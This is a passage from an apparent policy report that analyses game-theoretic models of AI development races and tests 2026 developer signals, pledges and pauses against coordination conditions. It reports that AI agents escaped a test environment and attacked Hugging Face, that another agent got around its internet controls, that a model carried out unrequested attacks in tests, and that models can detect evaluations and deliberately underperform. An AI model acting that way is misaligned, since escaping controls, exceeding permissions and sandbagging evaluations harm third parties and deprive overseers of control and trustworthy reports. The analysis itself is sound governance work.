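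The signals that Cacciamani's networks learned to use have the same weakness as the levers. They get their meaning while the team trains together, so a newcomer wouldn't know how to respond to them. When their partners kept changing, people had similar trouble with symbols that had no obvious meaning. A signal for agents from different developers should therefore name the recommended actions in terms that they all already understand, and its designer should test it on pairs of agents that have never trained together.

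## Models of AI developers who cannot see each other's progress

Companies and states that build AI systems also face a coordination problem. Each may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but it can't see how far its rivals have got or whether they have really stopped. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built several formal models of such races. Most contain no shared signal, but they help a designer judge when one would work.

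### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A signal can help only if each developer would stop once it was sure that the others would. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, shows that this depends on a single inequality. In its model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

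A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *g* is greater than *c*, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is less than *c*, they are in a stag hunt, which has one equilibrium where both keep to the baseline and another where both accelerate.

The inequality also shows how much trust a country needs in the stag hunt. If its rival accelerates, both countries incur *c* anyway, so accelerating too still gains *g*. A country should therefore keep to the baseline only if the probability *p* it gives to its rival doing so is at least *g*/*c*. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 1/4, so that *g* is 2. If *c* is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, each must be at least two-thirds sure that the other will keep to the baseline, and if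 *c* is 10, it need only be 20 per cent sure. Evidence that racing is more dangerous can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and then reduce the trust each country needs to keep to the baseline.

This assumes that a second racer adds no further danger, one of the assumptions that Abraham and colleagues say later work could change. If the first racer added less than *g* to the cost and the second added more, the game would be Chicken, and private recommendations could help.

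Repetition can support restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earn the same at either pace before then, and both accelerate forever once either has done so. A country that accelerates first gains *g* only if AGI arrives in that round, but it makes the cost *c* certain. Restraint is then an equilibrium if *c* is greater than *g* times the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If *g* is 2 and *c* is 1, that chance must be below one half. The threat of permanent acceleration therefore deters acceleration best when AGI seems far away. It also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs ways to verify commitments.

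*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a pause in building superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field, can be in each state's interest. Critics of a ban usually assume that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's model, a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, while a state that pauses to maximize safety never does but is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1, and each state loses *C* in a catastrophe. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states.

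| Chance of winning by racing alone | Payoff from losing safely | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 68% | 0 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 82% | 0.3 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

A signal could change what the states do only in the fourth column. In the last column, each state pauses even if it expects the other to race, because racing has become too dangerous for the state that races.

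A gap in capability can rule out a mutual pause. Suppose the leading state would win 95 per cent of the time if both states chose the same pace, and losing safely is worth nothing. With the same advantage from racing as in the first row, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. But if *C* is below 3.9, no signal can persuade the state behind to pause. It would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause, because racing is its only real chance of winning.

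Roussel and colleagues think that states are coming to see *C* as larger, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not where any government puts *C* relative to the thresholds. *C* is also measured against the value of winning, which governments may now rate more highly too. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban. The model is still a counterexample to the claim that a pause must be against a state's interest. None of these models measures how developers compare the danger with the prize, which determines the game they are in.

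### A pause that depends on a warning

This example is original to this report. Two developers each decide once whether to pause or race, and neither sees the other's choice in time to respond. The table gives a developer's payoff.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. A developer therefore does better by pausing if *p* is greater than 1/2.

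Suppose both developers have been racing, and an outside body sets up a warning that fires half the time. When it fires, each developer independently sees it with probability 0.8. Each plans to pause if it sees the warning and race otherwise. A developer that sees the warning knows there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival saw it too, so pausing is worth 2.4 and racing 1.8. A developer that sees nothing knows there is still a 1 in 6 chance that the warning fired. Its rival then pauses with probability 1/6 × 0.8, or about 13 per cent, so it races. The plan is therefore an equilibrium. It gives each developer an average of 1.64, compared with 1 if both always race.

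As with any signal, both developers could still ignore the warning. But the reasoning that prevented coordination in the electronic mail game doesn't apply, because neither developer confirms that it has seen the warning.

A developer may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever warning it saw. If the chance of this is *q*, a developer that sees the warning expects its rival to pause with probability 0.8(1 − *q*). This is at least 1/2 as long as *q* is no more than 37.5 per cent. With a more visible warning, the plan would still work at higher values of *q*, up to 50 per cent if both developers always saw the warning.

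The plan is more sensitive to the reward for racing alone. If that reward is *v*, a developer must put the probability that its rival will pause at 1/(4 − *v*) or higher. If the developer has no doubt that its rival is willing to stop, the warning works until *v* reaches 2.75. At *v* = 4, racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so even a warning that both developers are certain to see has no effect.

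### Knowing how close the rivals are

A public body could reveal how capable each developer is instead of recommending a pause. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study whether this makes a race safer in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, two states draw capability levels at random from the same range, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the state that performs better is more likely to win. The winner deploys the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1, and the loser's payoff is lower the more hostile the two states are. If there is a disaster, both states get 0.

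Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: neither state knows either state's capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. In the first case, the states choose the same safety level, which is lower when they are more hostile and when luck matters less. When both capabilities are public, the size of the gap between them matters a great deal. The table, calculated from the model's payoffs, covers a race where losing is as bad as a disaster and small leads count for a lot (the decisiveness parameter is 10).

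| Lead in capability | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 80% | 58% |
| 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 90% | 9% |

A state that is far ahead can be careful without much risk of losing, while two states that discover they are level both cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public capabilities lead to less risk on average than private ones, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory.

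This model has a public signal, since both states see the same information about their types. But the signal includes no recommended actions, and each state responds only to what it learns about the gap. A designer who wanted the benefit without the harm might publish the gap only when it is large, but this would work imperfectly because states that heard nothing would infer that the gap was small.

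### Learning late that a rival has stopped

A developer may also be slow to discover that its rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose technologies advance at the same speed until each firm stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on the more advanced technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

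Fudenberg and Koh begin with remarks from January 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. These remarks are only weak evidence that developers are in a stag hunt. A developer in a stag hunt would say this, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could too, because it also gains when its rivals pause.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race always ends. The firms go at least as far as a firm without a competitor would, but no further than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stayed at its current level. A firm that stops at this upper limit knows that its rival will see it stop and will then have no reason to continue. In one example, where the firms compete for shares of a growing market, the lower limit is 1.9 units of progress and the upper limit is 3.5. Both limits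 would be 1.0 if market shares didn't depend on technology, so competition pushes the technology further even when nothing is hidden.

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. While the rival continues, the firm that stopped first loses ground and the danger remains. In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current rate of profit, while racing until disaster is worth 1.18 times that rate. A firm that stopped first and whose rival never noticed would get 0.74 times that rate. If the average delay is more than 15 units of time, racing forever is an equilibrium, because the rival would respond too late to compensate the firm that stopped first.

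With a shorter delay, every equilibrium in this example eventually ends the race. Each firm still wants the other to stop first, so both may go past the upper limit while they wait. If each firm detects the other's stop quickly enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. A firm gains little by outlasting its rival, because the rival would soon notice if the firm stopped, and both lose steadily while they continue.

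Doubt about the rival can do more harm than delay does. Suppose the average delay is 2 and each firm may be a type that never stops. With the payoffs above, the outcome depends on the probability each firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race forever |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms stop at once, or both firms race forever |
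| Above 17% | Two willing firms are increasingly unlikely to race forever (at most 4.4% if the chance is one half) |

The required levels of trust are low here because stopping together is worth much more than racing. The pause example has less extreme payoffs, so a developer must be at least 62.5 per cent sure that its rival is willing to stop.

Faster detection can make firms either more or less likely to stop, because they can stop in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows, which is safer if the other will notice quickly. Or both can stop at an agreed time, but then each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting if proof comes quickly. If each firm believes there is an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop, stopping together is an equilibrium while the average delay is above about 2.3. At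 delays between 2.3 and 0.56, both firms always race forever. Below 0.56, stopping becomes possible again, because the rival responds quickly enough to a firm that stops first.

This model has no shared signal, since each firm learns privately and late that the other has stopped. A signal would help most at the middle level of trust, where it could set a time for both firms to stop and lead each to expect the other to do so. At the lowest level it would fail, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other had stopped. A designer who combined a stopping date with better monitoring would therefore have to check that the monitoring did not make the firms less likely to stop on that date.

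### Slowing down and hidden capabilities

Developers can slow down without stopping for good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in AI safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. When the firms pace themselves, they stay level with the threshold as it rises. A firm that gets ahead of the threshold eventually pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up, and a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up.

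Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms race, and safety advances at 60 per cent of full speed. Pacing then lowers each firm's annual profit growth by 4 percentage points, so both prefer it to racing if the risk from racing is equivalent to a constant hazard of more than 4 per cent a year.

That preference doesn't guarantee that they will pace. At low levels of risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. These results cover strategies that depend only on the current state of technology and safety. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

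Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer a firm hides a capability, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, so hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. In this model, transparency helps mainly because a firm that breaks away can expect a prompt response. This is compatible with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that states may cut safety when they learn that they are level, because the states in their model choose safety levels only once and can't use what they learn to respond to a rival's later choices.

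The firms receive no message in this model, but both see the safety threshold, which gives them a common reference for how fast to go. At intermediate risk, an announcement that both should keep to the threshold could move them from racing to pacing, but at low risk neither would follow it for long.

### How much a common rule could slow a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a takeoff period to estimate how much is at stake. The period begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A larger share brings the end of the period closer and improves the company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe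 at any company destroys what all three stand to gain.

Racing companies get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common rule, set to maximize their combined payoff, would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and reduce that probability to about 4 per cent. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for research, and set the pull of the commercial prize so that they would do so in the model. Only the 69 months and the 4 per cent are outputs of the model, and they depend on those choices. If the takeoff took less than about 13 months, or the original risk was below about 12 per cent, no setting for the prize would produce the assumed behaviour.

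Gan mainly tries to explain why the companies race so fast. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. A company might still refuse the delay because it prefers earlier profits and ignores the danger to its rivals, but these two reasons would only justify refusing a reduction of up to 0.0075. The contest for the prize accounts for the rest. If Gan removes the contest first, over 90 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk disappears. If he averages over both orders of removing the contest and the neglect of rivals' losses, the contest explains 65 per cent of the difference, or 44 per cent when the original risk is 25 per cent instead of 75.

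The model contains no shared signal, and adding one would not make the companies follow the common rule. Each company would gain by going faster than the rule allowed, so the recommended pace fails the obedience condition. Like firms in a Cournot market, the companies choose how much to do. If one company adopts the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow down, but not all the way to that pace.

Agreements to audit safety don't remove the incentive to race either. Even if every company raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the risk from racing would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Publishing research findings would work better. If every company published each finding immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan shows that all would slow to the coordinated pace. Unlike a signal, publication changes the payoffs. But real companies would probably publish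 late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

### Private warnings and selective disclosure

The developers in the pause example could trust the warning because neither of them controlled it. In practice, a developer may be the first to find evidence of danger in its own systems. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, describes two laboratories that each have a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

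In what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it acts only on evidence above a very high threshold. Even compelling warnings then fail to bring about joint action. The paper also finds that a laboratory that discloses evidence selectively, to make a danger look more severe, can make its rival doubt shared evidence in general.

Suppose a laboratory runs ten independent tests, each of which gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, and publishes only the most worrying result. Even if there is no danger, it will have an alarm to publish 65 per cent of the time. A rival that suspects this learns little from the alarm. If the laboratory had to name one test in advance and publish the result whatever it was, it would publish a false alarm only 10 per cent of the time.

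In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Unlike the outside warning in the pause example, this evidence becomes shared only if a laboratory chooses to disclose it. A designer who relies on such reports therefore needs the laboratories to report truthfully as well as obey her recommendations. Her task would be easier if an independent body ran the tests and sent both laboratories the same results.

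### Would a warning shot slow the race?

A serious accident would be harder to dismiss as a rival's manipulation. Some people worried about AI hope for a "warning shot", a disaster too small to threaten humanity but large enough to make developers cooperate. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that such a disaster would not slow developers down, because the winner of the race would still take nearly everything.

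Tan's argument rests on a comparison between deploying AGI first and letting a rival do so. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each side and *I* the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

- deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected harm from catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out of the comparison. Each side prefers to deploy first whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

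For example, let *V* be 5, *π* 0.8, *D* 20 and *I* 1. The expected payoff is −1 from deploying first and −4 from letting the rival deploy. Each side therefore rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the suicide region. If an accident convinces both sides that *D* is 40, the payoffs fall to −5 and −8, and deploying first is still better by 3.

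A warning might even speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer. Suppose each puts its own *π* at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. Deploying first is then better by 5 when *D* is 20 and by 7 when *D* is 40. The advantage grows because a developer that fears catastrophe more has more reason to prevent a rival it considers less safe from going first.

An accident could also convince developers that AGI is less likely to be safe than they thought. This does matter in Tan's model, because a lower *π* reduces the expected prize. With equal beliefs, halving *π* to 0.4 doubles the lowest *V* at which they race from 1.25 to 2.5. They would still race here, because *V* is 5.

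The argument's weak point is that it compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy at the same moment. Abraham and colleagues' model gives the same result in that case, since the shared loss also makes no difference to a country certain that its rival will accelerate. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. Yet his model also assumes that more time for safety research makes AGI safer, so both sides could gain by waiting together.

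Suppose that waiting would raise *π* from 0.8 to 0.95, with *D* at 20, and that each developer would then have an even chance of deploying first. Each would get 0.875 if both waited, compared with −1 from deploying now. If the only choices were to deploy now or wait until *π* reached 0.95, the developers would be in a stag hunt, and a warning shot could serve as a signal to wait.

But if either can deploy at any time, each will want to deploy just before the wait ends, when going first is worth 2.75. The other can foresee this and deploy a little earlier, and so on until neither waits at all. A warning shot is therefore more likely to work if it leads to a fixed-length pause that developers can't secretly cut short. If they can cut it short, Tan's pessimism seems justified.

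Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead. With the original numbers, deployment would be in the two sides' joint interest only if *V* were at least 11.25. A regulator could get them to act in that joint interest by making the first to deploy liable for an extra 40, twice what one side would lose in a catastrophe, if its AGI proved unsafe. The developer would have to deposit the money beforehand, since nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. Tan accepts that no developer could deposit enough to cover the end of the world, although smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployment. Alternatively, a treaty could guarantee the loser about 44 per cent of the prize.

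Tan also expects monitoring to have mixed effects. While both sides are far from AGI, proof that the other can't deploy soon would let each take more care. But once one side sees that the other is nearly ready, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize, so that the side that is behind has less to fear.

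## The signals AI developers have in 2026, tested against the conditions

In the pause example, both developers had decided in advance to stop if they saw a warning from an outside body. Real AI developers had no such warning in 2026, but they had a growing number of announcements, tests, pledges and agreements that might serve the same purpose. A designer can ask four questions about each of these signals. Do all developers see it and know that the others do? Would each gain by acting on it if the others did? Can those who supply the information make a danger look larger or smaller than it is? Who could rig or withhold the signal? These questions correspond to the conditions of common knowledge, obedience and truthfulness, and to the need for a mediator that agents can trust.

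### What each signal commits anyone to do

OpenAI publishes thresholds for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cyber capabilities. It limited the model's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers, and two days later it began releasing the model. The designation didn't require other developers to do anything.

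Outside evaluators also publish findings, though these don't oblige anyone to act. On 28 September, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

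The most influential disclosures of the year concerned an accident in July, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, each published a technical report in August. But developers can choose whether to disclose such incidents. In September, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, said that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adds that the two US agencies best placed to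 collect incident reports lack the power to demand them.

In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, but didn't promise to slow anything themselves. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

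Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September when he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei also proposed two other steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, but nobody has yet promised to carry them out.

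On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and audits of this kind do little to slow a race in Gan's model. A few days earlier, the US government announced a channel to China for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't bind either country to slow its developers.

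### The answers side by side

The table also includes OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses during the summer and autumn, because a developer that pauses also gives its rivals information.

| Signal | Do all developers see it, and know the others do? | Would each gain by acting on it if the others did? | Can the supplier shade it? | Who could rig or withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Critical" designation** | Yes | Unclear, as it names no action for rivals | Yes | OpenAI |
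| **Outside evaluations** | Yes, once published | Unclear, as they name no joint action | Less easily | A developer that limits access, or the evaluator |
| **Incident disclosures** | Yes, once published | Probably for fixing a shared weakness, unclear for slowing down | Yes, unless outsiders can check | The developer, unless a victim speaks first |
| **Separate pauses** | Often only afterwards | Probably for short pauses, unclear for long ones | Yes, as outsiders can't easily check their scope | The developer |
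| **Embedded evaluators** | The pledge, yes; the findings, only if someone shares them | Probably for admitting evaluators, unclear for slowing down | Less easily | The host company or the evaluator |
| **"Pacing the Frontier" letter** | Yes | It asks governments to act, not developers | Yes, as signing is cheap | Nobody, now that it is public |
| **White House Accord** | Yes | Probably for better controls; it sets no pace | Partly, depending on the auditor | The companies and their auditors |
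| **US–China channel** | No, it links governments | Depends on what the governments do next | Yes | Either government |

### Messages without instructions

Most of these signals do well on the first question and badly on the second. A developer that reads about the "Critical" designation knows its rivals have read about it too, but it doesn't know what they will do. One rival might slow down because the danger is closer than it thought, while another might conclude that OpenAI is ahead and speed up. For developers deciding how fast to go, the designation is more like the symbols in the experiment by Duffy and colleagues than like the messages that named an action.

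Some recent proposals name an action. On 30 November, Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The waiting period would be the better signal because every developer would know when it begins and how long it lasts, whereas a limit on intelligence would require developers to agree on how to measure intelligence.

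But a developer can still benefit from disobeying a clear instruction. It could secretly use its new model during the waiting period and gain up to three months on rivals that waited. Someone inside each company therefore has to be able to see whether it is following the rule, which is the strongest argument for embedded evaluators.

### Information that comes from the developers

OpenAI writes its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and announces the result. It has reasons to shade that result in either direction, because a lower rating would mean fewer restrictions and a higher one might impress customers and investors. The "Critical" designation required OpenAI to limit what it could sell, so rivals have some reason to believe it. They have less reason to believe a developer's announcement that its model has stayed below a threshold.

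Outside evaluators have less reason to slant their findings, but they depend on the developer for access. Mehta proposes weighting the hours experts spend testing a model by how much of it they can see. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and an hour with only the ordinary public interface counts as 0.2. A thousand hours of testing through that interface would count as only 200, before any adjustment for the testers' independence. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, but they show why a developer could advertise a lot of outside testing that found little.

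The model under test can also distort the result. Mehta cites evidence that advanced models can recognize an evaluation and deliberately underperform. A developer could then report a false result in good faith, and its rivals could not tell whether the model was safe or had underperformed. The truthfulness condition doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that an agent knows its own type.

Another weakness is that the UK institute's findings about Astra came out 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, too late to coordinate decisions about that release. They could still influence the next one.

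Incident disclosures are more credible when someone outside the company can confirm them. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, rivals might never have heard about it. Other important evidence may stay inside companies. According to Ya Libnan's article, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

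Embedded evaluators could see such evidence, so their reports come closest to the verifiable ones that make truthful disclosure possible. How much rivals should trust these evaluators depends on who chooses and pays them. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also claims that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The piece opposes Amodei's plan, and its claims don't show that either evaluator would hide anything. But a rival deciding whether to pause needs to trust the evaluator as well as the company, and it would have more reason to trust evaluators chosen by a public body and paid from a common fund.

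The evaluators also need rules about what they tell others. A report that goes only to the host company can't help its rivals coordinate. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would receive reports in a standard format and pass them to working groups independent of the laboratory that sent them. These groups would have plans ready for each kind of danger. The clearinghouse would meet more of the conditions than any existing signal, because the same body would collect the evidence and propose the response. But Mehta intends it to begin as a voluntary pilot, so a developer could still withhold its worst findings.

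### Would they stop if the others did?

Fudenberg and Koh quote remarks made at Davos in January, in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both favoured a pause that every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In July, the legal-policy publication Lawfare quoted a more formal statement by a market-leading company. The company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

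Like the remarks at Davos, this statement is only weak evidence of a stag hunt, because making it required no sacrifice. Headlines aren't conclusive either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, while the labs' leaders describe a stag hunt.

Companies' actions are better evidence. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is consistent with a stag hunt, in which pausing alone gives the worst payoff. But in that game, a believable pledge to pause would also have given rivals a reason to pause. Dropping the pledge suggests that Anthropic expected at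 least some rivals to race anyway, and it gave them less reason to expect Anthropic to pause.

The pauses later in the year seem to suggest the opposite. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped more of its work in September after another agent got around its internet controls. In November, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

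Each company paused mainly in response to problems with its own systems or safeguards, and was willing to lose a few weeks whatever its rivals did. A designer therefore may not need a signal to get developers to pause for short repairs. These pauses are weak evidence of whether the same companies would stop for a year, when a rival could use the time to overtake them. The pauses also overlapped only partly, and rivals often learned of them only after they had begun or ended.

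Amodei's statements also leave rivals unsure what Anthropic would agree to. In January he said he would prefer a pause that everyone joined. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still argued for slowing development. The two positions are compatible if he now thinks some competitors would never join, and one reason he gave was the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first. But he also cited the benefits of AI, which even a joint pause would delay. Rivals can be more confident that Anthropic wants a slower race than that it would join a complete halt.

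US officials mostly cite China as the reason not to slow down. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause". This is a prediction, and a verified Chinese pause would prove it wrong. Bessent also said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, which is a claim about payoffs. In the pause example, if a developer that paused alone got −8 instead of 0, it would need to be 90 per cent sure that its rival would pause before doing so itself, up from 50 per cent. A warning that each side sees only 80 per cent of the time would then fail to bring about a pause, even if both were willing to stop.

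Adding a distrusted developer can also undo an agreement among the rest. Suppose five developers have the original payoffs, but a pause helps only if everyone joins, so one holdout is as bad as a racing rival. If each developer thinks that every other has an independent 0.9 probability of pausing, the chance that all four do is about 66 per cent, and pausing is worthwhile. If a sixth developer enters and the others give it only an even chance of pausing, the chance that everyone else pauses falls to 33 per cent for each of the original five. All five then race, although their opinions of one another haven't changed.

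Including China is also difficult because a slowdown that keeps one side permanently behind is unlikely to satisfy the obedience condition for that side. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. That may reassure American officials, but Chinese developers would have to slow down in a race that the controls already make harder for them to win. The state newspaper China Daily criticized a safety framework that excludes China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

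The US government restricts particular AI models when it sees a more immediate danger, even though Bessent rejects a general pause and Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model.

### When following the same signal may be illegal

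Even developers who would all gain by pausing might hesitate, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing their good and bad effects on competition. Holland & Knight warn that a pacing agreement could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover it.

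Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of paying customers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement when the leaders of the other three publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination. According to Huamani, they don't object to each company slowing down on its own. The subscribers resemble the third player in the earlier matching game, who lost whatever his opponents gained by sharing a coin. Unlike him, they might also benefit from the coordination if it prevents a disaster.

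Developers can follow a signal that satisfies obedience without promising one another anything, and US courts generally don't treat similar behaviour alone as an agreement. Responding separately to a public warning from a government body should therefore carry less legal risk than a joint plan. But if the companies first discuss how they will respond, a court could treat the discussion as evidence of an agreement.

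A mediator that collects private reports and returns recommendations could carry even greater legal risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes an appeal court's decision to revive claims about pricing software shared by several competitors. The claims focused on the software's use of non-public data and its common price recommendations. A program that collected progress reports from AI laboratories and recommended a pace to each would have much the same structure. The plan that is best in theory, in which laboratories report truthfully and receive private recommendations, could therefore be the hardest to defend in court.

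*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The last column of the table applies the legal distinction above to each version.

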